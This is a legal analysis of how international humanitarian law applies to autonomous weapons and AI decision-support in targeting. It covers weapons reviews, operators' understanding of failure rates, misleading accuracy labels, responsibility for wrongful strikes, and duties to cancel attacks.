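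The Technical Annex also regulates warning signs around minefields, which are displays for people other than the weapon's operators. The signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and triangular ones must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres. They should carry the word "mines" in an official UN language and in the local one. This is modest evidence that states can usefully agree on such details. Three decades later, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, the official treaty record, lists 107 parties. States have been more cautious about operator interfaces. The CCW GGE (2025), the expert group on autonomous weapons, wrote in its December draft only that states "should" provide understandable interfaces.

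### Who sets off the mine

Many states decided that the 1996 rules were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether in the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of such mines. The United States has not joined it. The convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to incapacitate, injure or kill.

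Under this definition, whether a weapon is lawful can depend on who sets off the explosion. The ban applies if a soldier fixes a directional charge to a tree and runs a tripwire across the path, but not if the soldier decides when to fire the same charge with a switch, even though the wounds are the same. Docherty describes the convention as excluding mines that a human operator triggers. The definition does not state this exclusion, but it has that effect.

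*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), cited disarmament law as a model for making control a legal requirement. This is the best evidence for reading the mine treaties as rules about the human role itself. The memorandum pointed out that, under such a requirement, a commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without meaningful human control, whether or not the weapon caused an unlawful act.

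But the definition also requires that the mine be designed for a person to set off. A mine designed for a vehicle falls outside the ban, even if it carries an anti-handling device that explodes when somebody tries to move it. Nobody controls when an anti-vehicle mine explodes either, so if the states had objected to that lack of control, they would have had the same reason to ban both kinds. Their preamble refers instead to mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", mostly civilians and especially children.

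The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is even harder to reconcile with a general rule of human control. As the ICRC explains, a weapon can be exempt from the ban if it carries at most nine explosive submunitions, each built to find and attack a single "target object" and fitted with electronic mechanisms that destroy or deactivate it. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which find targets in this way, as autonomous weapons. The states made the machine's ability to find its own target a condition of the exemption because it helps to avoid indiscriminate effects over a wide area. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria cited the convention to the expert group in 2025 as an example of states adding to IHL for humanitarian reasons. Austria rightly used it to make that point, but it is a poor precedent for requiring human control.

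Docherty also cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which she attributed largely to their uncontrollable effects. Control over a weapon's effects is different from control over its release, since a soldier can choose exactly when and where to release a gas without being able to control where the wind takes it.

Alternatively, all these rules can be read as specific remedies for indiscriminate effects that imply no general standard. This reading fits the treaties' stated purposes better and explains why a timer can replace a guard. The ICRC lists the mine treaties under indiscriminate effects and calls them "indicative baselines" for a future treaty on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on an ICRC blog, reaches a compatible conclusion from the general rules of attack. It argues that an attacker may sometimes comply with those rules by relying on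 an autonomous weapon, and at other times only through significant human involvement.

The two readings do not entirely conflict, because a rule about what soldiers must do can also be a way to prevent indiscriminate effects. The one-hour limit, the guard on the directional mine and the 1997 definition all regulate the human role, but each applies to only one class of weapon. None of them supports a duty that would also cover the frigate's gun. The American premise therefore holds, but mainly because it is limited to "broadly applicable" standards.

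### What a weapons review examines

Most weapons have no treaty of their own, so the main legal check on their design is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They must also consider whether it may cause severe and lasting damage to the environment.

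The United States is not bound by Article 36 as a treaty rule and wrote in 2020 that it does not regard the article as customary law either. It nevertheless reviews its weapons and calls this good practice. The ICRC, by contrast, argues that the duty to respect IHL, which binds all parties to a conflict, includes an obligation to determine whether their weapons can be used lawfully.

Article 36 mentions neither interfaces nor training. Whether a review has to cover them depends partly on the words "means" and "method", which IHL does not define. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a reviewer may concentrate on hardware and software if an autonomous weapon is only a weapon. If it is also a method of warfare, the review has to include the tactics and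 procedures for using it, and so what the people involved are supposed to do. They think autonomous weapons most likely need review as both.

They also identify a choice that reviewers have to make at the outset. A reviewer can ask whether the machine can technically distinguish a tank from a bus, as though the machine had to comply with the law, or whether the machine's features help or hinder a person who has to comply. Since IHL binds people and not machines, the second approach is sounder, and it would be odd for a reviewer taking it to leave the display out of the review.

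The interface becomes decisive when reviewers rely on the operator to correct a weapon's errors. Suppose they find that the target profile of the frigate's gun sometimes matches small civilian aircraft, but approve the gun because the operator can cancel. They then need evidence that trained operators can see the track, recognise the aircraft and press the right button within twenty seconds. If the gun will operate only in a closed area where no civilian could be, its lawfulness may not depend on the display. Boulanin and colleagues report that reviewers increasingly approve weapons subject to conditions, and operator training could be one of them.

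How much a bad interface counts against a weapon also depends on the legal test. The United States asks whether a weapon is "illegal per se", meaning prohibited in all circumstances. Few interfaces are bad enough to rule out every lawful use. The ICRC's test for an indiscriminate weapon is stricter, since the weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances. If a naval gun's display is readable with three tracks but not with forty, the gun would probably pass the American test, but it could fail the ICRC's if the navy expects to use it in crowded waters.

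Perhaps for this reason, the United States treats interaction as something for reviewers to discuss rather than a ground for rejecting a weapon. Its 2020 commentaries describe legal reviews as "an opportunity to consider good practices in human-machine interaction". They advise reviewers to suggest ways of reducing the risk to civilians, and propose a new review when a new concept for using an existing weapon differs significantly from the uses already reviewed. That last proposal could cover much of human-machine interaction. Suppose a navy reviewed a gun on the assumption that an operator would approve each shot, and later decided to let it fire unless the operator cancelled. There would be a strong case for a new review even if no component changed. The Pentagon also requires a separate policy review for weapons that use autonomy in new ways, and that review also examines whether training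 is adequate.

The ICRC goes further and argues that a weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable for a review to be possible, because otherwise the reviewer cannot anticipate how it will behave. This gives the implied-requirement view some support from a source other than the rules on attack. But the argument depends mainly on predictability. After thousands of trials, a reviewer may know how often a system mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat without being able to explain any one mistake. Deciding how many mistakes are too many is difficult. Some reviewers consulted by Boulanin and colleagues thought that even a 5% failure rate in identifying targets had to be judged case by case. The mine Protocol gives figures for how much failure is acceptable, but no treaty does this for autonomous weapons.

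States conduct these reviews themselves, without international oversight or agreed standards. Even if Article 36 covers interfaces, outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone tested one.

### Software that advises, and software that changes

It is less certain that decision-support software needs a legal review at all. The program that scored the warehouse applies no force, and the United States describes such programs as "tools to aid decision-making" rather than as weapons. If everything that informs an attack were a means of warfare, maps and weather forecasts would need review too.

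"Method of warfare" is the more promising category. An army changes how it fights when it stops building target lists from analysts' reports and starts taking them from software that ranks thousands of buildings a day. If the concept includes the procedures for attacking, the new procedure arguably needs a review, and a sensible review would have to examine the software. Boulanin and colleagues also note that the components of an autonomous weapon may be spread over several connected systems, so a program that passes coordinates straight to a missile may be part of the weapon even if it runs in another building. The case for review is strong when the software's output largely determines who or what the army attacks, and weak when it is one source among many. But the case depends on how to read two undefined words, and states have not settled that. The Article 57 duty to verify the target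 applies either way.

Learning software raises a different problem, because it may change after reviewers approve it. The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review if machine learning changes a weapon's functioning in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. The United States recommends checking whether any modification poses legal issues. Neither position specifies how large a change must be to require a new review. If engineers retrain a target-recognition program every week, a state might reasonably prefer to lock the software between reviews and release updates in batches, rather than conduct a full review each time.

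According to Boulanin and colleagues, several states hold that a weapon should not be able to learn to exceed the mission parameters its commander set. States have paid less attention to software that retrains on new data between missions, though this is more likely to happen. Software that changes during an attack is a greater problem, because no review could be done quickly enough to cover the changes.

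An update can also make a system more accurate but its users less reliable. Suppose the analyst who works with the warehouse program has learned that it tends to mistake grain stores for ammunition stores, and always checks for this error. An update fixes this but introduces a rarer error, so that the program now sometimes marks a school with a new fence as a military compound. The overall error rate has fallen, so a reviewer who looks only at performance may see no reason to object. But nobody has told the analyst about the change, so the analyst keeps checking for grain stores and may miss the new error.

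## Whether an attacker must understand the system

An analyst whose software changes without warning still knows what the program is for, but no longer knows when it fails. Lawyers and diplomats use "understanding" for both kinds of knowledge and at least two others, which helps explain how states can agree that operators must understand their systems while disagreeing about what IHL requires of them.

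### Four levels of understanding

The table separates the four levels, using the frigate's gun and the program that scored the warehouse.

| Level | The frigate's gun | The warehouse program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what the system is for | It shoots down fast objects closing on the ship | It picks out buildings that may hold ammunition |
| Failure: when the system goes wrong | Small civilian aircraft sometimes match the profile | Grain stores sometimes get high scores |
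| Prediction: what will happen in this attack | Whether anything civilian that matches the profile will fly through the strait while the gun is active | How likely it is that a score of 87 in this district is right |
| Explanation: why the system produced an output | Which radar measurements made this track match | Which footage, calls or reports raised the score to 87 |

A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. A sailor can predict high water from a tide table without being able to explain tides. The engineer who wrote the gun's software may be able to explain every shot afterwards, but she cannot predict what the gun will do on Sunday morning if she doesn't know that a flying club uses the strait.

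The legal experts at the 2022 workshop described by Bruun and colleagues focused mostly on whether the user can predict what an autonomous weapon will do and how it might fail. They thought the user should know what kinds of people or objects the weapon might strike, what influences whether and when it strikes, and which features of the surroundings could affect it. They thought the user should also know how and when to interact with it, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how the weapon might malfunction or misidentify a target. None of this requires the user to explain an individual output. Several participants argued that requiring deep technical knowledge of the programming would be neither legally nor practically feasible.

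One suggestion at the workshop was that users need to know how an algorithm works if it recommends actions, but not necessarily if it only describes the past. That distinction is hard to maintain in targeting. The warehouse program only describes a building, but a commander may bomb the building because of that description.

### Blind firing

The ICRC has made the fullest legal argument that some of this knowledge is compulsory, at least for autonomous weapons. It has four steps.

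1. An attacker must direct each attack at a specific military objective, with a weapon whose effects the attacker can limit as IHL requires.
2. Users who cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects in the circumstances cannot anticipate those effects.
3. Users who cannot anticipate the effects can neither direct the weapon nor limit what it does.
4. Using the weapon is therefore like firing blind, which makes the attack indiscriminate.

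The ICRC applies this reasoning to weapons as well as to attacks. If a weapon's design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC considers the weapon indiscriminate by nature, so nobody may use it. If the design is acceptable but a particular user cannot anticipate the weapon's effects in a particular attack, only that attack is unlawful.

One of the ICRC's examples is a weapon that attacks a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The ICRC holds that it is also an indiscriminate attack if the user does not know what else could trigger it. Under the second claim, the user would break the law even if the only vehicles in the area turned out to be troop carriers.

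The first premise restates Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, but lawyers disagree about the word "specific". According to Bruun and colleagues, some think a class of targets can be a specific military objective, while others think that for autonomous weapons the objective must be one particular target. On the narrower reading, the frigate's captain breaks the rule however well she understands her gun, because she never selects an individual missile. The ICRC does not condemn such guns, so its argument depends on something closer to the broader reading.

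The third premise is true only of the effects that matter legally. If a weapon is released over a stretch of desert that contains only an enemy tank column, its user may not know which tank it will hit, or why, yet almost anything it hits will be a military objective. The United States made a similar point in 2020, when it proposed that an operator can respect distinction by using an autonomous weapon in an area that is itself a military objective. The user needs to know less about the machine when the surroundings are emptier, but still has to know that the weapon will stay inside the area and whether anyone there has surrendered.

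Most of the dispute concerns the second premise, which uses three verbs for tasks of very different difficulty. Soldiers often use weapons they could not explain. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb probably cannot say how the receiver corrects for errors in the satellites' clocks, and nobody thinks that makes the attack unlawful. But she does need to know that the bomb flies to a set of coordinates, not to the lorry parked there, because the lorry may drive off. The ICRC also uses guided bombs as an analogy, saying that an attacker has to know whether a bomb follows a laser or a satellite signal to judge how smoke or false signals would affect it. An attacker can know when the bomb fails in this way without knowing any engineering.

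In the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), Jonathan Kwik agrees that IHL does not require users to be engineers, but argues that AI makes failure harder to anticipate. An experienced commander can sense when a rocket launcher would put civilians at undue risk, but no amount of experience would let her foresee that a reflection from a stained-glass window might make an otherwise reliable weapon fail.

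A defender of such weapons can reply that testing makes up for an operator's lack of understanding. In 2020 the United States proposed that an operator can also satisfy distinction by intending to attack military objectives with a weapon that selects them with "sufficient reliability". If a gun made three mistakes in ten thousand realistic trials, the captain arguably does not need to know how it works.

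This reply succeeds against a general duty to explain, but an attacker still needs to know when the system fails, because test results hold only for conditions like those of the test. Kwik proposes that programmers, reviewers and commanders agree on an "intended operational environment", for example towns of low to medium density, regular enemy forces, daylight and no extreme weather. A commander who stays within it can rely on the reviewers' assessment, but she has to know its limits and notice when she is about to exceed them. She also has to expect the enemy to adapt, since an enemy who learns what fools a sensor will use it.

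The ICRC is less convincing on swarms, whose behaviour users can predict only as a range of probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such systems. But artillery shells also scatter around the aiming point, and a gunner who knows how widely they scatter can reasonably anticipate their effects. Whether a commander can do the same with a swarm depends on how well the commander knows the probabilities. Human Rights Watch claims in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially. If so, reliability figures for these systems may be inaccurate, and the case for relying on tests is weaker for them than for shells.

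The blind-firing argument therefore supports a duty to know when a weapon fails and to predict its effects well enough for the particular attack, but it gives much less support to a duty to explain each output. It also applies less well to decision-support systems, which the ICRC's paper leaves aside. A bomb dropped on the warehouse lands where the pilot aims it, however good or bad the decision-support software is. If the building turns out to be a grain store, the commander was wrong about what it was, and the relevant rule is the duty to verify.

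Sari and Evans (2026) argue in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that some legal judgements, such as whether a person is a civilian, depend heavily on context. Explanation may matter more for these judgements, because operators who do not know what a machine considered, or how much weight it gave each factor, cannot satisfy themselves that its answer is lawful. Relying on the answer anyway may breach their duties even if it happens to be right.

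An explanation is only one source of reassurance. The operator who saw launch tubes under a tarpaulin did not need to know why the software had flagged the lorry. Without footage, she would need the reason, because it might be the only thing she could check. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, discusses press reports that Israel treated frequent changes of phone and address as possible signs of membership of an armed group. An analyst who knows a person was flagged for this reason can ask whether that person kept moving because of the bombing.

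### The American test of reliance

The United States asks whether the user was justified in relying on the machine. Under the Draft Articles, which it quoted in 2024, a combatant who relies on autonomous functions must do so in good faith, in light of the information available at the time, and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on the function's expected performance, the alternatives "consistent with customary military practice", and the urgency of the situation.

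The test does not mention understanding, but applying it requires some understanding of the system. A combatant who has no idea how well a function will perform has no expected performance to rely on. An officer who avoids learning the error rate because it might slow the strikes down is also not acting in good faith. In the same submission, the United States says that one possible cause of unintended escalation is operators who lack "an adequate understanding" of a system's capabilities and limitations.

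The two approaches differ most when knowledge is poor and time is short. Under the ICRC's minimum standard, a user who cannot sufficiently anticipate a weapon's effects may not use it. The word "sufficiently" allows some flexibility, but urgency does not make up for a lack of knowledge. The American factors can offset one another, so a captain with a missile closing on her ship might lawfully rely on a function she would have to distrust without that threat.

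The ICRC and the United States also treat alternatives differently. The ICRC asks what precautions would have been feasible with another weapon, including one that is not autonomous, and holds that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify skipping those precautions. The American reference to customary practice is narrower. If every unit in an army uses the same software, an officer might argue that checking by hand is no longer a customary alternative.

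Urgency needs a similar qualification, because an attacker can create it. The captain did not choose the hurry caused by an approaching missile, but a headquarters that generates a thousand targets a day and assigns six people to check them has created its own. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The American text does not draw this distinction, although due diligence would be a weak requirement without it.

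### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are moving through a district and 20 of them are military. Software examines them all and flags 19 of the military vehicles (95%), but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 civilian ones (5%). The operator sees 68 flags, of which 19, or about 28%, are correct.

A display that describes this software as "95% accurate" is telling the truth, since the software classified 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would have classified 980 correctly, and so would be 98% accurate. Accuracy in this sense is nearly useless to an operator who wants to know whether the lorry on the screen is military. The answer to that depends on how many military vehicles are in the district, as the same software shows in other places:

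| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 800 | 760 | 10 | 99% |

Half the traffic must be military for the label to match the share of flags that are right. For that share to reach 95% in the first district, the software would have to flag only one of the 980 civilian vehicles, instead of 49.

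Even careful writers can confuse these figures. Wolf first defines the "rate of false positives" as the share of civilians a method wrongly classifies as targets, which is 5% here, but later uses the phrase for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 72%. The United States' 2020 test for software that advises attackers has a related gap. It covers how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, but the "incidence of military objectives" is listed only in a separate passage, on estimating civilian losses from autonomous weapons. An operator who has to weigh the output against the "operational context" could consider the number of civilian vehicles, but only if someone has thought to treat that number as part of the context.

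An operator who sees "95% accurate" and approves a strike without opening available footage breaches the duty to verify, just as the operator who approved by reflex did. A flag raises the probability that a vehicle is military from 2% to 28%, which is enough to justify looking at it but far from enough to justify bombing it. At ten minutes a vehicle, one analyst would need more than eleven hours to check all 68. If she correctly rejected 45 of the civilian vehicles and wrongly rejected one military one, 22 would remain, of which 18, or about 82%, would be military. On Wolf's reading of "feasible", the check is feasible if this benefit outweighs the delay and the missed target. Here it almost certainly does, unless the vehicles are about to open fire.

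The check must also be able to find the error. As an illustration, Wolf cites, without vouching for it, a disputed account in *+972 Magazine* that operators using Israel's Lavender system checked only that a proposed target was male. Such a check would catch women whom the software had flagged by mistake, but not men flagged by mistake.

The label matters most to an operator who has no footage, no other source and no time to find one. Even if he has done everything feasible to verify the target, he may not strike something he knows is probably civilian. He would have to hold back if the display showed 28%, but because it shows 95%, he may reasonably think he can go ahead. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, an article on proportionality, argues that attackers must exhaust precautions before and during any weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. His commander is also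 bound by this, and cannot skip the search for better information by deciding that a 28% chance of destroying a rocket launcher is worth the risk.

In this example, someone has to combine the software's test results with an estimate of local traffic to get the missing figure. Test engineers can measure how often the software flags military and civilian vehicles, but they cannot know how many of each will be in a particular district two years later. Intelligence staff can estimate the traffic but may never have seen the test results.

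Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of this process, including the choice of software, the features it looks for and the score at which it flags something. Otherwise, careless identification could lead to an attack on the wrong target despite sound legal analysis, as when lawyers correctly approve an attack on one factory but a pilot flying too high bombs a similar-looking one. He considers establishing the error rate a precaution in its own right. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly argues that the duty must include measures to ensure that a decision-support system is accurate and reliable.

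This is persuasive about what the duty covers but less so about whom it binds. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who tests software in peacetime is not obviously doing either. The article more clearly covers the headquarters staff who bring the software into a campaign. An officer who lowers the score needed for a flag will find more military vehicles and endanger more civilian ones, without having looked at any of them. Lowering the score is planning, so the officer has a duty to ask the engineers for their figures and combine them with the local estimate. Kwik similarly divides the work for autonomous weapons between the state, which supplies accuracy figures, tested limits and training, and the commander, who applies them to the situation.

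### Responsibility for a misleading display

Now suppose the planners had worked out the 28% figure but left "95% accurate" on the screen. The operator with no other source approves a strike, and it kills a family in a farm lorry. The United States holds that lawyers must judge a decision under IHL by what the person making it could know at the time, not by what emerged later. Bruun and colleagues found that states and experts seem to accept that an incident is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the party had taken due care. The operator probably meets that standard. His excuse would be weaker if he knew the district was holding a market, or if his last ten flags had turned out to be tractors.

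The planners had the figure, so they cannot use the same excuse. Neither can a commander who never asked for it, if her staff had it on file. The ICRC holds that commanders must decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them, and must do everything feasible to obtain what they need. Those sources include a commander's own staff. The attack can therefore still be unlawful even if the label excuses the operator.

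The state is in the weakest position. It acts through everyone in its armed forces, who between them knew that most flags were wrong. It can therefore fail to do everything feasible to verify a target even if the person who pressed the button did all he could. This reading fits a duty that armies can only perform collectively, but it is more an inference from the general rules than settled law.

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are enough to prevent accountability gaps, and that commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline to bear that responsibility. State responsibility seems to cover the misleading display. Command responsibility in criminal law is poorly suited to it, because it holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, and an operator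 who reasonably believed the display has committed no crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, which usually requires much more than carelessness.

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how these questions arise in practice, although many facts remain uncertain. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, write that it killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. They cite reports that intelligence staff knew parts of the target database relevant to Minab were out of date, and that someone had raised concerns years earlier about the school's classification. A former analyst said that internal rules required a review of developed targets every three to five years, but that records had gone years without one.

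If these reports are accurate, an officer looking at the target needed to know when somebody had last checked the record, and knowing how the algorithms worked would not have helped. Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than accidental, and that the analysts' warnings suggest commanders should have known of the risk. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an internal report attributed the misidentification to human error rather than the technology. But a bad interface could have contributed to that error, since people make more errors when they can't see how old the data is.

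Minab is weaker evidence that AI caused the failure, because a slower staff working from the same database could have bombed the same school. Woodcock and Dorsey respond that speed removes chances to notice a mistake. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours and an ambition to generate up to 1,000 an hour. At 1,000 targets an hour, spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 people working at once.

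They also warn that such speeds may change what counts as a reasonable mistake. The United States would assess such duties by professional standards, which can fall if armies get used to approving targets that nobody has time to check.

Designers are harder to hold responsible. Sari and Evans point out that the state deploying a product is obliged to make it comply with the law of armed conflict, but industry is not. On the American view, designers answer for decisions governed by IHL, but choosing a label for a screen years before a war will seldom be such a decision. A military engineer who sets the flagging score for next week's strikes is much closer to planning an attack. When the designer is an outside company, the state's most practical option is to put its requirements in the contract.

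Additional Protocol I also imposes duties to teach and advise. Article 83 requires states to spread knowledge of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and to include them in military instruction. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches and ensure that their subordinates know their obligations. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to advise commanders on applying these treaties and on what to teach the armed forces about them.

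All three articles concern knowledge of the law, and none expressly requires a state to teach anyone how a machine fails. One can argue that teaching an operator to verify targets is pointless if he can verify them only with software whose flags he cannot interpret. The duty to prevent breaches in Article 87 is a firmer basis for this argument than the duty to teach. A commander who learns that her operators take "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of flags are right can help prevent breaches by correcting that mistake or changing the display.

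States have asked for technical training more directly in texts that do not bind them. The Political Declaration on military AI provides that endorsing states "should" train personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limitations and to mitigate automation bias. According to West, 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. British military guidance requires an analysis of how much understanding each group of users needs, but Sari and Evans note that this requirement falls under an ethical principle. The guidance contains almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

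The legal adviser required by Article 82 needs technical information too. She cannot advise the commander whether another check is necessary if she receives only the accuracy label and is not told that 49 of the 68 flags were wrong.

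## Whether the law requires feedback and a chance to intervene

Even an attacker who knows exactly how a system fails may learn of new circumstances after starting it, such as a bus parking beside the target or a ceasefire taking effect. The ability to respond depends on feedback, meaning the information people receive from the weapon, its surroundings and the place it strikes, and on whether they can still stop the attack.

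### Four kinds of feedback

| Feedback on | The frigate's gun | The strike on the warehouse | Its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own state | Whether the gun is in automatic mode and its radar works | Whether the video is live and how old the database is | Noticing a fault or a wrong setting |
| The target | Whether the new track is still closing on the ship | Whether the enemy has emptied the building | Checking that it is still a military objective |
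| Civilians nearby | Whether an airliner is flying behind the missile | Whether a family is in the yard | Reassessing the expected harm |
| What happened after the strike | What the gun hit and where stray rounds fell | Whether the building held ammunition and who died | Correcting the next attack |

An interface can provide some information well and still omit other information the operator needs. The Pentagon's rule on feedback, for example, concerns system status, so a display could satisfy it by showing that the system is working, even if the operator had no way to learn that civilians were nearby.

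### When illegality "becomes apparent"

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the duty to verify, this clause does not specify who must act.

Quéguiner (2006) concludes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binds people at every level, above all those carrying out the attack. If an aircrew sent to bomb a command centre sees a red cross on the roof, they must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask for confirmation. They may not bomb without it. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge he is about to shell cannot assume that the planners took them into account.

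Some states wanted a narrower duty. Switzerland once accepted the obligations in Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I only for commanders at battalion level or above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. The United Kingdom declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people with "the authority and the practical possibility" of cancelling. Requiring practical possibility is reasonable, since a person cannot do the impossible. Requiring authority causes more difficulty, because a navy could give its best display to a sailor who isn't allowed to cancel the attack. The sailor could still warn someone who is, but only if the ship has a quick way to pass the warning on.

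It might be enough for a machine to detect the change. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that nothing in Article 57 requires human judgement, and that machines may one day apply it as well as people do. He nonetheless holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using outside evidence or evidence it gathers itself, and he calls this at least partly a design requirement.

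On Jensen's account, a weapon that turns away when its camera no longer detects a tank could satisfy the clause. That works for changes the camera can detect, but not for a ceasefire or a hospital's phone call telling headquarters that it has moved. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Brazil understood "apparent" as "becoming aware", which also describes a person more naturally than a sensor.

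### Whether there must be a channel

The clause is conditional, so one could argue that it covers only information the user happens to receive. On this reading, the user of a munition without a radio never has to cancel an attack, because the munition sends no information back. Similarly, a rule that a school must evacuate when the fire alarm rings does not by itself require the school to install one.

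This seems right about the wording, but other duties cover much of what the wording leaves out. Quéguiner writes that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information about the target. The ICRC holds that people must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. An officer who turns off a working radio to avoid hearing bad news has failed to take a feasible precaution, even if nothing "becomes apparent" to him.

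A NATO operation on 14 April 1999 shows how the duties work together. Aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Kosovo several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. According to Quéguiner, the planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look. It found civilian as well as military vehicles, and NATO cancelled the attacks. The civilian vehicles became apparent only because the planners had arranged this check. Quéguiner approves of their response but adds that they might still be liable for not having these doubts before the first attack.

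The duty to have a channel therefore comes mainly from the duty to verify, and applies only as far as is feasible. The treaty's clause on cancelling attacks does not include the word "feasible", although the ICRC adds it when restating the duty. On the treaty's wording, people may be excused for not learning that an attack should be cancelled, but they must stop it if they do learn this and are able to.

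Decision-support systems raise the same problem. Suppose that at noon a commander approves the warehouse strike for six o'clock, and at four an analyst reclassifies the building as a shelter. The software might alert the strike cell, or it might only change a colour on the analyst's screen. An automatic alert between two computers in the same headquarters is easy to set up, so it would be hard to call one infeasible.

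### Four weapons

The ICRC argues from these duties that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that users can monitor the circumstances and, where appropriate, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It also relies on the duty to choose means of attack that avoid or minimise civilian harm. In some circumstances, that duty may require a commander to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not, or to use a non-autonomous weapon.

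Jensen gives field cannon as an example of a weapon whose attacks cannot be cancelled once launched, and quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first person who "hurled a rock in anger". The law evidently does not require that people be able to stop every weapon in flight. But a gunner firing an unguided shell chooses where it will land, and it usually lands within a minute or two, leaving little time for circumstances to change. The battery can also suspend the attack between shells, and must do so if an observer reports a bus on the road.

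A fire-and-forget missile guides itself to a target the user picked, but the user may be unable to divert it after launch. This matters more the longer the flight, and some cruise missiles fly for about 100 minutes. Other guided weapons let the user divert them after launch. Quéguiner recounts an April 1999 NATO briefing about a pilot who launched a weapon at a radar, then noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

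Legal writers disagree about whether an air force that has both kinds of weapon must use the one it can steer. Quéguiner argues that attackers must use the most precise weapons in their arsenal where practically possible, but acknowledges that most writers leave the choice to the attacker. His view fits the treaty better, because the duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons applies even when the expected harm would not be excessive. But a pilot who has to stay near the target to guide a bomb may come under fire, and that risk counts in deciding what is feasible.

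An operator may be unable to intervene in a single shot from a defensive gun. The frigate's operator has twenty seconds, but a system that protects a tank from a rocket fired across a street may have less than one second. A weapon that waited for approval would not stop the rocket, so it is not a real alternative. The crew can still turn the system off if a crowd gathers around the tank, and the frigate's captain can take her gun out of automatic mode when a lookout reports light aircraft heading for the strait. For these weapons, the duty to cancel applies mostly to the decision to leave the system on, and the captain needs information about civilian traffic before any of it appears as a target.

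The hardest case is a loitering munition with no radio link, which circles an area until it detects a target. Jensen cites a description of the Israeli Harpy NG, which attacks enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. The description suggests that limits on such a weapon's range may provide some control without human monitoring. The ICRC also accepts a fallback for autonomous weapons that do not allow intervention, which must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them. The mine rules similarly accept a timer.

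A timer solves the problem of a munition that finds no target, but it doesn't help if refugees camp beside a real radar in the fifth hour and the munition finds that radar in the seventh. The commander could not have seen them at launch, and nobody can call the munition back. Over open sea, the same nine hours might be unobjectionable. Boulanin and colleagues report that the dominant approach among states is to require the legal assessment to be closer to the use of force the more an environment changes and the more likely civilians are to be there.

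These cases support requiring a way to stop a weapon unless the commander can reasonably foresee that nobody will need to stop it. The ICRC's general statement about design goes further. But the duty to choose means with care binds a commander deciding between available weapons for a particular attack, and it does not follow that engineers must build a deactivation switch into every autonomous weapon. The ICRC largely accepts this, since it offers a fallback for weapons without a switch.

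### Infeasible by design

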